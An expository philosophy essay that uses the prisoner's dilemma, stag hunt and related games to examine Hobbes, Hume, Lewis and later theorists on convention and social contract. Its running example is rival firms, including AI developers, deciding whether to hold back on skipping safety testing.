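# Conventions and social contracts as explanations of mutual restraint among competing developers

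## Why rivals hold back, and the games used to describe it

Philosophers use the concepts of convention and social contract to explain why people keep to a common pattern of behaviour. Roughly, a convention lasts because nobody gains by departing from it alone, and a social contract is a pattern that everybody prefers to a state in which nobody complies. Both ideas are much older than the mathematics now used with them. They apply to rivals as well as friends, including neighbours who leave each other's property alone and, lately, companies racing to build powerful AI. The behaviour to be explained in such cases is restraint, which means not doing something that would give one an advantage over a competitor.

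Suppose two firms sell competing products, and no law requires them to test fully. Full testing is slow and expensive, and a firm that skips it reaches the market sooner. Each firm would still rather that both tested than that both skipped, because two untested products mean accidents, lawsuits and nervous customers. Suppose also that both firms test year after year. Their shared preference is not enough to explain this, and a little game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) shows why.

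### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

Each firm has two options, so there are four possible outcomes. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one of the parties, with higher numbers for outcomes that party prefers. Payoffs need not represent money or selfish interests. If a firm's owners hate the thought of injuring a customer, their payoffs reflect that too. For most purposes, only the order of the numbers matters, not the size of the gaps between them. Game theorists write the payoffs in a table, with one party's options as the rows and the other's as the columns. Each cell lists the row party's payoff first, then the column party's.

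A best reply is the choice that gives a party its highest payoff against a particular choice by the other. A choice is dominant if it is the best reply to everything the other might do, so a party with a dominant choice does not need to predict what the other will do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best reply to the rest, so no party could do better by changing only its own choice. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for any of the parties.

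### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The firms cooperate by testing and defect by skipping the tests.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column firm tests, the row firm gets 3 by testing and 5 by skipping. If the column firm skips, the row firm gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. The row firm does better by skipping in both cases, so skipping is its dominant strategy. The payoffs are symmetric, so skipping is dominant for the column firm too.

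If both firms test, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by skipping. If only one tests, that firm can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by skipping too. If both skip, neither can gain by switching alone, since a firm that starts testing drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both firms prefer the outcome in which both test.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked for the RAND Corporation after the Second World War, are usually credited with discovering the prisoner's dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor separately tempts to confess. In 1950 Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times, and they did not defect in every round. Flood and Dresher took the game to be a counterexample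 to the view that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Nash, who commented on a draft, pointed out that behaviour over a hundred rounds does not show that defecting would be irrational in a single round. That seems right, but equally, the table describes a single encounter, so it does not show that defecting is rational for rivals in an industry, who usually have many.

The trap can arise even when only one firm is ruthless. Suppose the column firm is more scrupulous, so that exploiting a rival that tests is worth only 2 to it instead of 5. It would now test if it expected its rival to test. But skipping is still dominant for the row firm, and the column firm knows this. Its best reply to a rival that skips is to skip (1 against 0), so both firms skip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a case like this a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, because the argument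 depends on what each party knows about the other's payoffs and rationality. In the ordinary version, each needs to know only its own payoffs.

Two firms that took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 each, less than the 3 each gets when both test, so alternating is no substitute for steady mutual restraint. This is the one conclusion that depends on the exact numbers.

### The stag hunt, and deadlock

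The other table comes from an example by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a version with two hunters. Hunters at their posts in a forest can wait for a stag or go after hares. Everyone gets more from a stag, but only if everyone hunts it, while a hunter who goes after hares is sure to catch one.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
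| **Hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hunting hares yields 1 whatever the other hunter does, while hunting stag yields 2 if the other also hunts stag and 0 if not. Each hunter's best reply is therefore to match the other, so neither choice is dominant. Both hunting stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, though the second is worse for both hunters. A hunter who switches alone falls from 2 to 1 in the first and from 1 to 0 in the second. If the hunters choose differently, each would gain by switching alone.

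Whether a hunter should hunt stag depends on how far he trusts the other. If the other hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 2*p* on average while hunting hare always yields 1, so stag is the better choice only when *p* is above one half. At exactly one half, he is indifferent. If both hunters choose at random with even odds, they are in a third equilibrium, but the slightest change in either hunter's confidence upsets it.

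In a stag hunt, a firm has no incentive to stop testing as long as its rival tests. But it may stop merely because it doubts that its rival will keep testing. It then lacks assurance, meaning sufficient reason to believe that the others will comply.

Both firms prefer mutual testing to mutual skipping in both tables, so this preference does not settle which table describes their situation. That depends on whether a firm does better by testing or by skipping when its rival tests. The firms may not even share the preference for mutual testing. In a deadlock, at least one party prefers general defection to general cooperation.

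### Hobbes: the covenant and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes described the predicament in *Leviathan* (1651), long before anyone drew such tables. His chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery* concerns life with no common power to keep people in awe, which philosophers call the state of nature. People there are near enough equal that the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or in league with others. They fight for gain, for safety and for reputation. Even someone who would happily live within modest bounds has to fear those who would not, and the most reasonable protection is to strike first. Hobbes calls this condition war even on days without fighting, because there is no assurance of peace. Those who invade for gain look like players in a prisoner's dilemma, while the moderates who strike out of fear are closer to hunters in a stag hunt who settle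 for hares.

In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes argues that the way out is for each person to give up the right to all things, provided others are willing to do the same. No one has reason to do it alone, since that would only make him prey. Mutual promises are not enough, because whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after".

Hobbes's solution in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth* is for every person to covenant with every other to give the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same. This gives the sovereign the strength to punish those who break their covenants, and Hobbes wants the punishment to be greater than the benefit anyone could expect from the breach. In the first table, a penalty of 3 for every defection would be enough. It would reduce the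 payoff for exploiting from 5 to 2 and the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to −2. This changes the game so that cooperating is dominant and mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

Hobbes also answers an objector, "the Foole", in *Of Other Laws of Nature*. The Foole grants that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them, but he doubts that breaking one is always against reason, especially when the gain is large enough to put a man beyond the power of others. Hobbes confines the dispute to cases in which the other side has already performed, or in which some power can compel performance. He replies that an act that could be expected to end in ruin does not become wise because it happens to turn out well. He adds that nobody survives the state of war without confederates, and that confederates will not knowingly keep a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help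 him. They might accept him by mistake, but he cannot reasonably count on that.

This reply works well against a breach that others will notice. It is much weaker against a secret breach, and weaker still against a party who would need no allies after winning. Hobbes says that no one who tries to seize a throne can reasonably expect to succeed, and that success would teach others to try the same. Both are claims about what is likely, and they could be false in a particular case.

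### Hume: the oars and the original contract

David Hume, the Scottish philosopher, starts from much the same selfishness and scarcity, and describes a kind of order that needs neither force nor promises. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he writes that two men rowing a boat pull the oars by convention, though they have never promised each other anything. Each has an interest in pulling if the other does, and each can see that the other shares this interest. Hume explains respect for property in the same way. A man leaves his neighbour's goods alone provided that the neighbour leaves his alone. People adopt the rule gradually, as they learn from experience the disadvantages of breaking it, and the same experience gives them confidence in how others will act.

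Rowing is an easy case, though. Hume used the example again in the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, where he wrote of conduct that "loses all advantage if only one perform". This fits the stag hunt well enough, since a lone stag hunter gets nothing and his partner gains nothing by deserting him. But a thief among honest neighbours does gain, at least the first time.

In *Of the obligation of promises*, Hume describes a harder case. One farmer's corn is ripe today and another's will be ripe tomorrow, and both would profit by working together on both days. But once the first farmer's corn is in, he has no motive to return the favour. The second farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. Hume's remedy is a form of words, "I promise", by which a person accepts the penalty of never being trusted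 again if he breaks his word.

That penalty is close to the one Hobbes threatened the Foole with. Unlike Hobbes, Hume argues that promises cannot have created the earliest conventions, because a promise has no meaning until people have a convention of treating certain words as binding.

In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume argues against the theory that government rests on the consent of its subjects. He grants that consent played a part in the earliest human societies, and he calls it the best foundation of government where it exists. But he argues that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. He also denies that people consent to a government just by staying in the country. He compares this to saying that a passenger accepts the captain's authority when he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea.

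His deeper objection applies even if the subjects really had promised to obey. They would need a reason to keep their word, and that reason is that society could not survive if people did not keep their promises. But society could not survive without obedience to government either, so the same reason supports obedience directly and the promise adds nothing. This also applies to the two firms. If they had signed an agreement to test, their reasons for honouring it would have to include interests that might have kept them testing without one.

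The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Hume's argument as a criticism of Hobbes, although the writer Hume cites in the essay is John Locke. Hobbes has a partial defence, since he never thought words alone could bind anyone and relied on enforcement instead. But his founding covenant has to bind people before there is anyone to enforce it, so his own worry applies that whoever performs first cannot be sure the others will follow.

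Later contract theorists have mostly stopped looking for an actual agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes them as asking whether people would agree to a set of rules, each for their own reasons, because they expect to do better under it than in some baseline condition such as the state of nature. Showing that everyone has reason to endorse a rule does not explain why anyone keeps it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both parties prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each would still gain by defecting. Hume's example of the rowers illustrates a different explanation, which the philosopher David Lewis made precise in 1969: people keep to a pattern because, given what the others are doing, they would not gain by leaving it. The question, then, is whether restraint between rivals lasts because no one would gain by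 abandoning it unilaterally or because everyone prefers it to no restraint.

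## What makes a regularity a convention

Lewis wanted to explain how language could rest on convention. Nobody ever met to decide what English words would mean, and the first speakers would have needed a language to reach an agreement. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis therefore defined convention without appealing to agreement. He drew on Hume's account of property and on the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied games in which the players' interests coincide. One of Lewis's examples concerns commercial rivals who refrain from competing on price.

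### Coordination problems

Suppose two people want to meet and neither cares much where. Each should go where the other will go, so each has to predict the other's choice. Drivers on a two-lane road face a similar choice between left and right. Lewis calls these situations coordination problems: the parties' interests mostly coincide, and at least two combinations of choices are proper coordination equilibria.

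A coordination equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no one would have been better off if any single person, himself or someone else, had chosen differently. This is stricter than a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no one would have gained by changing his own choice. A coordination equilibrium is "proper" if each person would have done worse by changing his own choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both firms skipping their tests is a Nash equilibrium but not a coordination equilibrium, because if one firm starts testing, the other's payoff rises from 1 to 5. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter who deserts the stag hurts both himself and his partner, who is left with nothing, so neither wants either of them to desert.

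Lewis requires at least two proper coordination equilibria because a problem with only one is too easy. The parties can often find a single good way to fit their choices together by thinking about the payoffs, but when there are several, they may not be able to work out from the payoffs which one the others are aiming at.

### How precedent sustains itself

People solve coordination problems when their expectations of each other fit together. Someone who is certain that the others will do their part has a decisive reason to do his own. In practice he is never certain, and the payoffs determine how confident he needs to be. In one of Lewis's examples, two people each choose between options A and B. A person who chooses A gets 3 if the other also chooses A and −26 if the other chooses B. If he chooses B, he gets 0 if the other chooses A and 1 if the other also chooses B. If *p* is the probability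 that the other chooses A, then A is better for him only when 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) > 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be above 0.9.

Larger groups can make this worse. Lewis imagines a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10. If even one does not, the millionaire keeps whatever the others sent. The men would all be better off if everyone paid, but Lewis would keep his $10, because no amount of mutual reassurance could make him confident enough that the other 999 would pay.

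An agreement is one good source of confidence. Lewis thinks it need not include a promise; people need only declare what they now intend to do, even if each reserves the right to change his mind. But if someone makes a promise so strong that he would keep it whatever the others did, keeping it becomes his dominant choice, and the others can simply adjust to him.

People who cannot communicate may still settle on an option that stands out. Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York on a given day, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Precedent can also make an option stand out, and Lewis thinks this is the more common way. In his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. The call could resume only if one person rang back while the other waited, and residents came to follow the rule that the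 original caller rang back. On Lewis's account, each success gave them more reason to expect the same next time, and this expectation gave them a reason to follow the rule again. They could also see that others had the same experience and would form the same expectation. The first success could come from luck or from a story that everyone had heard.

Precedents can be ambiguous. Suppose Ann called Bob yesterday and rang back when the line went dead. If Bob calls Ann today and the line goes dead again, the precedent could mean that Ann rings back or that the original caller does. Lewis answers that people tend to notice the same analogies, and that further cases eliminate some of the readings. The economist Robert Sugden, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, argues that people also have to coordinate on this shared sense of how a pattern continues. The same difficulty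 could arise between rival firms. If two firms each delayed a product that failed a safety test, one might think they had set a precedent for all products and the other only for products of that kind. Their restraint could then break down even though neither had decided to end it.

### Lewis's definition

Under Lewis's first definition, a regularity in a recurrent situation is a convention if everyone in a population conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. They must have this preference because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity is a proper coordination equilibrium.

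He then refined the definition. His final version, which Verbeek (2008), in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, quotes in full, allows for occasional exceptions. A regularity is a convention if the following are true in almost every instance of the situation, and if it is common knowledge in the population that they are:

1. Almost everyone conforms.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
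3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Given that almost everyone conforms, almost everyone wants any further person to conform as well.
5. There is an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, about which almost everyone has the same kind of preference: given that almost everyone followed it, they would want any further person to follow it too.

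The conformity condition rules out agreements that nobody keeps. In the Third Hague Convention of 1907, states agreed not to fight undeclared wars, but most of their later wars with each other were undeclared. In *Reply to Jamieson* (1976), Lewis says this was not a convention in his sense, and suggests that people may call it one out of hope or politeness. A convention can also outlive the agreement that started it. Lewis describes four campers who agree that each will look for firewood in a different direction. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and one has been replaced by a man who never heard of it, but each still searches in his own direction so that he has the ground to himself.

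The expectation condition excludes cases where people happen to act alike without relying on each other, and the similar-preferences condition excludes serious conflicts of interest.

The fourth condition requires that if only one person is not yet conforming, I want that person to conform, whether it is me or someone else. Lewis illustrates what this excludes with an example about clothes. Suppose people like to dress as the majority does, but many of them are nasty and would also enjoy sneering at a few badly dressed people. If everyone dresses alike, nobody wishes he had dressed differently, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the nasty people wish that someone else had, so Lewis denies that dressing alike is a convention here. He admits that readers may find this odd, and replies that he is analysing only his own concept.

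The requirement of an alternative excludes things people would do anyway, such as eating and sleeping. It also excludes unconditional restraint, which a party would keep whatever the others did. If every firm tested its products because its owners could not bear to injure anyone, universal testing would be a regularity but not a convention, since each firm would keep testing even if the others stopped. Hobbes's remedy, a penalty large enough to make cooperation dominant, fails the same requirement because it leaves the firms with no other pattern to settle on. Punishment does not always remove the alternative. Laws against driving on the left support the American convention of driving on the right, but they are not what sustains it. Lewis points out that he would drive on the left, despite the highway patrol, if he expected everyone else to.

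Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Nobody could think all of these thoughts, and Lewis doubts that people often get beyond the fourth level. His version requires only that people have reason to believe each step, and one public event can provide this. If a firm announces its prices in a newspaper that all its rivals read, each rival has reason to believe that the others have seen the announcement and that they have reason to believe the same about it. The common knowledge requirement excludes restraint that rests on a misunderstanding. Suppose each of two firms holds back because it thinks the other does so out of habit and would continue regardless. Both correctly predict the other's conduct, but neither knows that the other's restraint partly depends on its own.

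### The contented oligopolists

The rivals in Lewis's example are "contented oligopolists", a small number of firms that dominate a market and are happy with things as they are. The cost of their raw material varies, so they must keep changing their prices. A firm that charges more than the others tends to lose market share, while one that charges less threatens its competitors, who retaliate. So each tries to price within the range it expects from the others.

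Competing firms cannot discuss what prices to set, because an explicit agreement would be a conspiracy in restraint of trade. They can still reach a tacit understanding by responding to each other's prices. For example, one firm may become the price leader, moving first when costs change and taking care to choose a price that will satisfy everyone. The others follow. If this works a few times, each firm expects the leader to lead and the others to follow, and the practice sustains itself like the rule about telephone calls in Oberlin.

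In this case, restraint means not undercutting. A price cut might well be profitable on any single day, since the retaliation comes later. Lewis recognizes that the case does not divide neatly into separate games. Treating each business day as a game leaves out customers who compare one firm's price today with another's tomorrow, while treating each week as a game assumes that firms choose a complete plan every Monday and don't reconsider it during the week. He therefore drops the requirement of separate coordination problems and refers instead to each firm's preference for conforming if the others do. This removes the artificial boundaries, but the preference still depends on the firms' fear of what would happen after a price cut.

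It is less clear that each firm wants all the others to conform. No firm wants a rival to undercut it. But if a rival charged too much, the other firms would presumably gain its customers, and an ambitious firm would welcome this. The example works only if the firms are contented, meaning that they value an orderly market more than a chance to grow at a rival's expense.

The arrangement can be a convention even though the customers want it to collapse, because for Lewis a convention is always relative to a population, and the population here is the sellers. A convention of restraint among competitors may benefit them while harming everyone else.

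### Conventions without a common interest

Many later writers think that Lewis required too much of a regularity for it to count as a convention. Sugden argues that some conventions settle conflicts, and uses the hawk-dove game to explain how property conventions work. In this game, two people want an item worth 2, and each can fight for it (hawk) or give way (dove). If both give way, they share it.

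| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Hawk** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each party to a fight loses 1 here, because Sugden's argument requires a fight to be worse than giving way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints a payoff of ½ for each party, which cannot be right, since fighting would then be dominant and nobody would give way.

Suppose whoever already has the item fights for it and the other gives way. The possessor gets 2 and would get only 1 by offering to share, while the newcomer gets 0 and would get −1 by fighting, so each would lose by departing from the rule alone. But the newcomer would be better off if the possessor departed from it, since the two would then share the item, so the rule is not a coordination equilibrium and cannot be a Lewis convention. It still looks like a convention, because the opposite rule, by which possessors give way to newcomers,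 would be just as stable if everyone expected it. In his example about dividing up grazing land, Lewis avoids this difficulty by supposing that nobody ever thinks it worthwhile to take another person's portion.

Sugden also recognises conventions of reciprocity. Two academics who exchange houses every summer would each find it easier to leave the other's house in a mess. Each may look after it anyway because the other will retaliate next year if he doesn't. Because they repeat the exchange, looking after each other's houses can be an equilibrium, even though a single exchange is a prisoner's dilemma.

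The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf offers a general definition that covers these cases. It relies on the idea of a correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced. Suppose two people want to have dinner together, but one prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. Each gets 2 from meeting at his favourite, 1 from meeting at the other place and nothing from eating alone. If they always go to Luigi's, the same person always does better. If they choose independently at random, there is an equilibrium in which each goes to his own favourite with probability two thirds, but they meet only four times in nine and average ⅔ each. If they instead toss a coin that both can see, and go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails, they always meet and average 1½ each. This is a correlated equilibrium, because neither has any reason to ignore the result of the toss if the other follows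 it.

In a correlated equilibrium, people let their choices depend on some signal, and no one can gain by ignoring it while the others follow it. The equilibrium is strict if anyone who ignored the signal would do worse. A traffic light is one such signal. In the property example, the signal is who already has the item.

Vanderschraaf defines a convention as a strict correlated equilibrium that is conditionally self-enforcing. Each person has a decisive reason to do his part if he expects everyone else to do theirs, but at least some people would have had a decisive reason to act otherwise if they had expected something different. All of this must be common knowledge. The parties need not want each other to conform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this in practice removes the fourth condition from Lewis's definition, and Vanderschraaf thinks the result is closer to what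 Hume had in mind.

"No one gains by deviating alone" is therefore only the weakest of three ideas:

| | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare Nash equilibrium** | No one would gain by changing only their own choice | Both firms skip their tests in a single prisoner's dilemma |
| **Broad convention** | Each would also lose by departing alone, and different expectations would have sustained a different pattern | Newcomers leave things to whoever already has them |
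| **Lewis convention** | Each also wants the others to conform, given that nearly everyone does | Drivers keep to the right |

The firms in the prisoner's dilemma would skip their tests whatever they expected of each other, so they do not reach the second level. Lewis counts staying with the stag hunt as a convention, though philosophers disagree about whether hunting hares is one too.

Mutual restraint usually satisfies the extra requirement in Lewis's concept, that each party want the others to conform. A firm that tests its products is normally glad if its rivals do the same, and the difficulty is to explain why it tests its own. In unrestrained competition, each firm may be willing to carry on as long as its rivals do, while wishing that they would stop. Such a pattern could be very stable without being a Lewis convention.

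### Verbeek's defence

Verbeek mainly asks whether moral norms could be conventions. Critics object that moral norms are needed most where interests conflict, while Lewis's conventions apply to situations where interests coincide. Verbeek replies that a few changes to Lewis's definition are enough to answer this objection. He drops the requirement of similar preferences. He also defines a convention by what people expect of each other instead of what they do, so that a norm can survive a period of violations.

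Verbeek then returns to Hume's two farmers, but simplifies the case by having them decide at the same time whether to help each other. Each gets 2 if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, he gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma if it happens only once, and Verbeek accepts that no convention of helping could then arise. But suppose that after each season there is a probability *p* that they will face the same choice again, and that one farmer helps in the first season and then copies what the other did the season before. The other farmer can expect a total of 2/(1 − *p*) if he always helps. If he never helps, he gets 3 in the first season and 1 in each later season, for an expected total of 2 + 1/(1 − *p*). Verbeek says that helping is better when *p* is above one third, but the threshold from his own formulas is one half.

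This is not yet a convention, because among farmers who copy each other, someone who always helped unconditionally would do equally well, so nobody has a reason to prefer copying. Verbeek therefore supposes that people sometimes make mistakes. Two copiers would respond to a single mistake by taking turns to punish each other. He proposes a rule that avoids this. A farmer who wrongly refuses to help loses his good standing, and regains it by helping once without getting help in return. If everyone else follows this rule, each farmer's only best reply is to follow it too. Never helping is also stable, so the rule has an alternative.

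Verbeek concludes that the rule meets Lewis's fourth condition, which he takes to mean that conforming is the only best reply when everyone else conforms. His argument supports that much, but Lewis also requires each person to want the others to conform. A farmer who has just lost his good standing would prefer a neighbour who helped him anyway to one who followed the rule and let him go without. This exception is small, since it arises only after a mistake, but it is enough to make the farmers' rule a broad convention rather than a Lewis convention. A similar doubt applies to the oligopolists, because a firm that has cut its prices, by mistake or otherwise, would rather its rivals didn't retaliate.

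Even so, the reply answers the original objection, because a convention can hold between people whose interests conflict sharply, as long as they expect to meet again. Lewis's stronger concept may be the wrong one for restraint that depends on punishment.

### Must people know that there is an alternative?

The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that the parties to a convention need not know of an alternative. He imagines an isolated society with only one language, whose members believe on religious grounds that no other language is possible. Their language is surely still conventional. Burge agrees with Lewis that there must be an alternative, but he thinks it is enough that the practice arose by historical accident and that, with similar effort, the participants could have learned another that served much the same purpose.

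Lewis's *Reply to Jamieson* answers a closely related objection by the philosopher Dale Jamieson. Lewis says that people need only have certain preferences now, and need not know what they would want in some imaginary situation. Before sailing past the Sirens, Odysseus preferred being tied to the mast when he heard them to being free, although he knew that he would want to be free once he heard them. Lewis's definition concerns preferences like the one Odysseus had beforehand. People can also have such preferences without ever having thought about them. Lewis is confident that Jamieson prefers a cold beer to a poke in the eye with a burnt stick, although Jamieson has probably never considered the question.

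This makes Lewis's requirement much less demanding, but Burge's case still counts against it. People who are certain that no other language could exist may have some preference about using one, but it is hard to see how that preference could be common knowledge among them. Burge's view seems better for explaining restraint. If firms in an industry have always tested their products and none has imagined doing otherwise, their practice may be more stable as a result. Burge says that "inertia, superstition, and ignorance" help to keep conventions in place.

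In a more recent objection, Stotts argues in *Conventions without knowledge of conformity* that some clear examples of conventions exist among people who do not know that they and the others are conforming. This may well be right about language. It is less plausible for rivals who hold back only because they expect the others to, since a firm that could not tell whether its competitors were complying would lose its reason to comply.

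### Do conventions bind?

Lewis tries to explain why people often criticise those who break conventions. Once a convention exists, conforming serves each person's own preferences, and he has reason to believe that the others expect and want him to conform. Other things being equal, he ought to do what serves both his preferences and theirs. If he doesn't, the others will be surprised and tend to think badly of him, and they may reproach, punish or distrust him. Lewis concludes that conventions tend to become norms.

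Verbeek thinks this is broadly right but exaggerated. By convention, a skull and crossbones on a bottle means the contents are poisonous. Someone who instead writes POISON on the bottle in large luminous letters departs from the convention, but nobody is likely to complain.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that even if Lewis conventions usually become norms, rational people could have one without regarding it as a norm at all. The ordinary idea of a convention already implies that people should comply. Gilbert also denies that a convention requires general conformity. Her example is a social circle in which the convention is to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, although hardly anyone still does. *Social Convention Revisited* (2008) connects conventions with what people owe each other. If one person owes another an action, the second has a right to it and is in a position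 to rebuke the first for not performing it. Reasons of self-interest do not create such a right, even when everyone knows about them. Gilbert traces this right to a joint commitment.

She also accepts that Lewis may have described something important even if it is not what people ordinarily mean by a convention, and that the two accounts are compatible. The example of the oligopolists shows how the accounts differ. If one firm cuts its prices, the others will be annoyed and will probably retaliate, as one would expect from Lewis's argument. But although they had good reason to rely on the firm's restraint, they had no right to it, so it would be strange for them to complain that it owed them a high price.

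## What makes a regularity a social contract

In the third chapter of *Convention*, Lewis defines social contracts separately from conventions. He expected readers to suspect that his conventions were just the social contract of Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, without its mythology and applied to things other than government, and he denies this. Amadae (2011), in *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention*, examines how Lewis separates the two and whether his account of the social contract works.

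On Lewis's definition, a regularity in a population's behaviour is a social contract if everyone conforms to it and everyone prefers general conformity to a certain state of general non-conformity, which Lewis calls the state of nature relative to that contract. Both the conformity and the preference must be common knowledge. Different contracts have different states of nature, and the context has to make clear which one is meant.

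The definition covers much more than government. Lewis, for example, applies it to language. English speakers would rather live among people who use the language truthfully than in Babel, where nobody could learn anything from what anyone said. Truthfulness in English is therefore a social contract, with Babel as its state of nature.

### What the definition leaves out

A regularity can be a social contract even if nobody agreed to it. Hume's passenger, who woke to find himself at sea, can be a party to the ship's social contract as long as he prefers a ship where people obey the captain to one where nobody does. An agreement alone also doesn't create a social contract. The states that signed the Hague agreement against undeclared wars had no such contract, because they kept fighting undeclared wars.

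The definition also doesn't require that anyone gain by complying, so a social contract need not be an equilibrium. The definition compares two conditions of the whole population, and a single person can rarely choose between them. If both firms tested in the first section's prisoner's dilemma, their testing would be a social contract, even though either could raise its own payoff from 3 to 5 by skipping.

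A social contract has to be better for everyone than one particular alternative, but it doesn't have to be fair or the best arrangement available. Whether a regularity counts as a social contract therefore depends heavily on which alternative it is compared with.

### The choice of a state of nature

Suppose an established firm and a newcomer both test every product for a full year. The established firm can easily wait that long, but the newcomer can barely survive it. They could both abandon the practice in at least two ways, by testing for only a month or by not testing at all. The payoffs below show how each firm ranks the three outcomes.

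| | Established firm | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| **Both test for a year** | 5 | 3 |
| **Both test for a month** | 4 | 4 |
| **Neither tests** | 1 | 1 |

Whether testing for a year is a social contract depends on the state of nature, even when the firms' behaviour and preferences stay the same. Both firms prefer testing for a year to no testing, so the practice is a social contract if the state of nature is no testing. The newcomer would rather test for a month, so the practice is not a social contract if that is the state of nature.

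Contract theorists disagree about the right baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes compares a set of rules with the state of nature and John Rawls compares it with "generalized egoism", while the economists Ken Binmore and James Buchanan start from the rules that people already have. Starting from existing rules gives everyone a veto over changes. If the two firms now test for a year, the established firm will object to cutting that to a month. If they now test for a month, the newcomer will object to extending it to a year.

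The most useful baseline for explaining behaviour is what the parties believe would happen if the practice collapsed. Whether the practice counts as a social contract then depends on their beliefs. A newcomer that expects everyone to settle on a month of testing after a collapse has no reason to prefer the present practice. If it comes to believe that the month would soon shrink to nothing, it has a reason, even though the practice itself hasn't changed.

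If the baseline is bad enough, almost any order counts as a social contract, including a tyranny, and many rival arrangements qualify at once. Both firms do better with a year or a month of testing than with none, but they disagree about which is best. The philosopher Gerald Gaus argues that we should expect this of realistic parties, who might agree that several contracts are better than none and still rank them differently.

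### If I want everyone to comply, why should I?

Someone who proposes to break a useful rule is often asked, "What if everyone did that?" The obvious answer is that everyone won't. Each firm has a reason to want both firms to test, but a firm that expects its rival to test gets 3 if it tests too and 5 if it doesn't.

Amadae argues that Lewis passes over this gap. Lewis says that people who prefer truthfulness to Babel have an obligation to be truthful, and he treats preferring universal truthfulness to being the only liar as part of the same outlook. But someone can be glad that their society has a language and still lie when it benefits them. If everyone did this, people would presumably stop believing each other, but a single liar is not choosing between honesty and Babel.

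Verbeek puts the general difficulty as a dilemma. If someone has other reasons to do what a norm requires, the norm is irrelevant to his decision, but if he has none, it is hard to see how the norm alone could make complying rational. The dilemma does not arise for conventions, because if people by convention meet at Grand Central Station, that is itself a reason to go there. A social contract provides no such reason merely by being a social contract, since every party may prefer to be the only one who does not comply.

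### Enforcement

Hobbes relies on the sovereign's power to punish. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory*, he starts from the radical premise that political authority rests on the self-interest of equal individuals and reaches the conservative conclusion that society can survive only if the sovereign has absolute authority.

But the sovereign needs soldiers, judges and gaolers to carry out his punishments, and they may find this dangerous or tedious. If they obey only because others would punish them for refusing, someone has to be willing to punish those others too, and so on. Enforcement therefore seems to depend on the compliance it was meant to explain.

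A defender of Hobbes can reply that the officers are in a different position from the subjects. A soldier who refuses an order while all the others obey will probably end up in prison, but if he expected the whole army to refuse, he would have little to fear from joining in. Each officer obeys because he expects the others to, much as drivers keep to the side of the road that other drivers use. This is a good reply, and it explains why regimes that look secure can collapse within days once soldiers doubt that the others will obey. But the defender then concedes something to Hume, because the force that enforces the other rules depends on a pattern of expectations.

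Locke also objected that absolute power is itself a danger. In the *Second Treatise* he mocks the idea that people would guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. Hobbes had already answered in *Leviathan* that the worst a government does to its people is slight compared with the miseries of civil war. The dispute is partly about what absolute rule should be compared with. It may well be better for everyone than civil war, but this doesn't show that everyone prefers it to a government with limited powers.

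### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 that people can owe each other compliance without having promised it. In his view, when people restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. This gives even someone who would gain by breaking the rules a moral reason to follow them.

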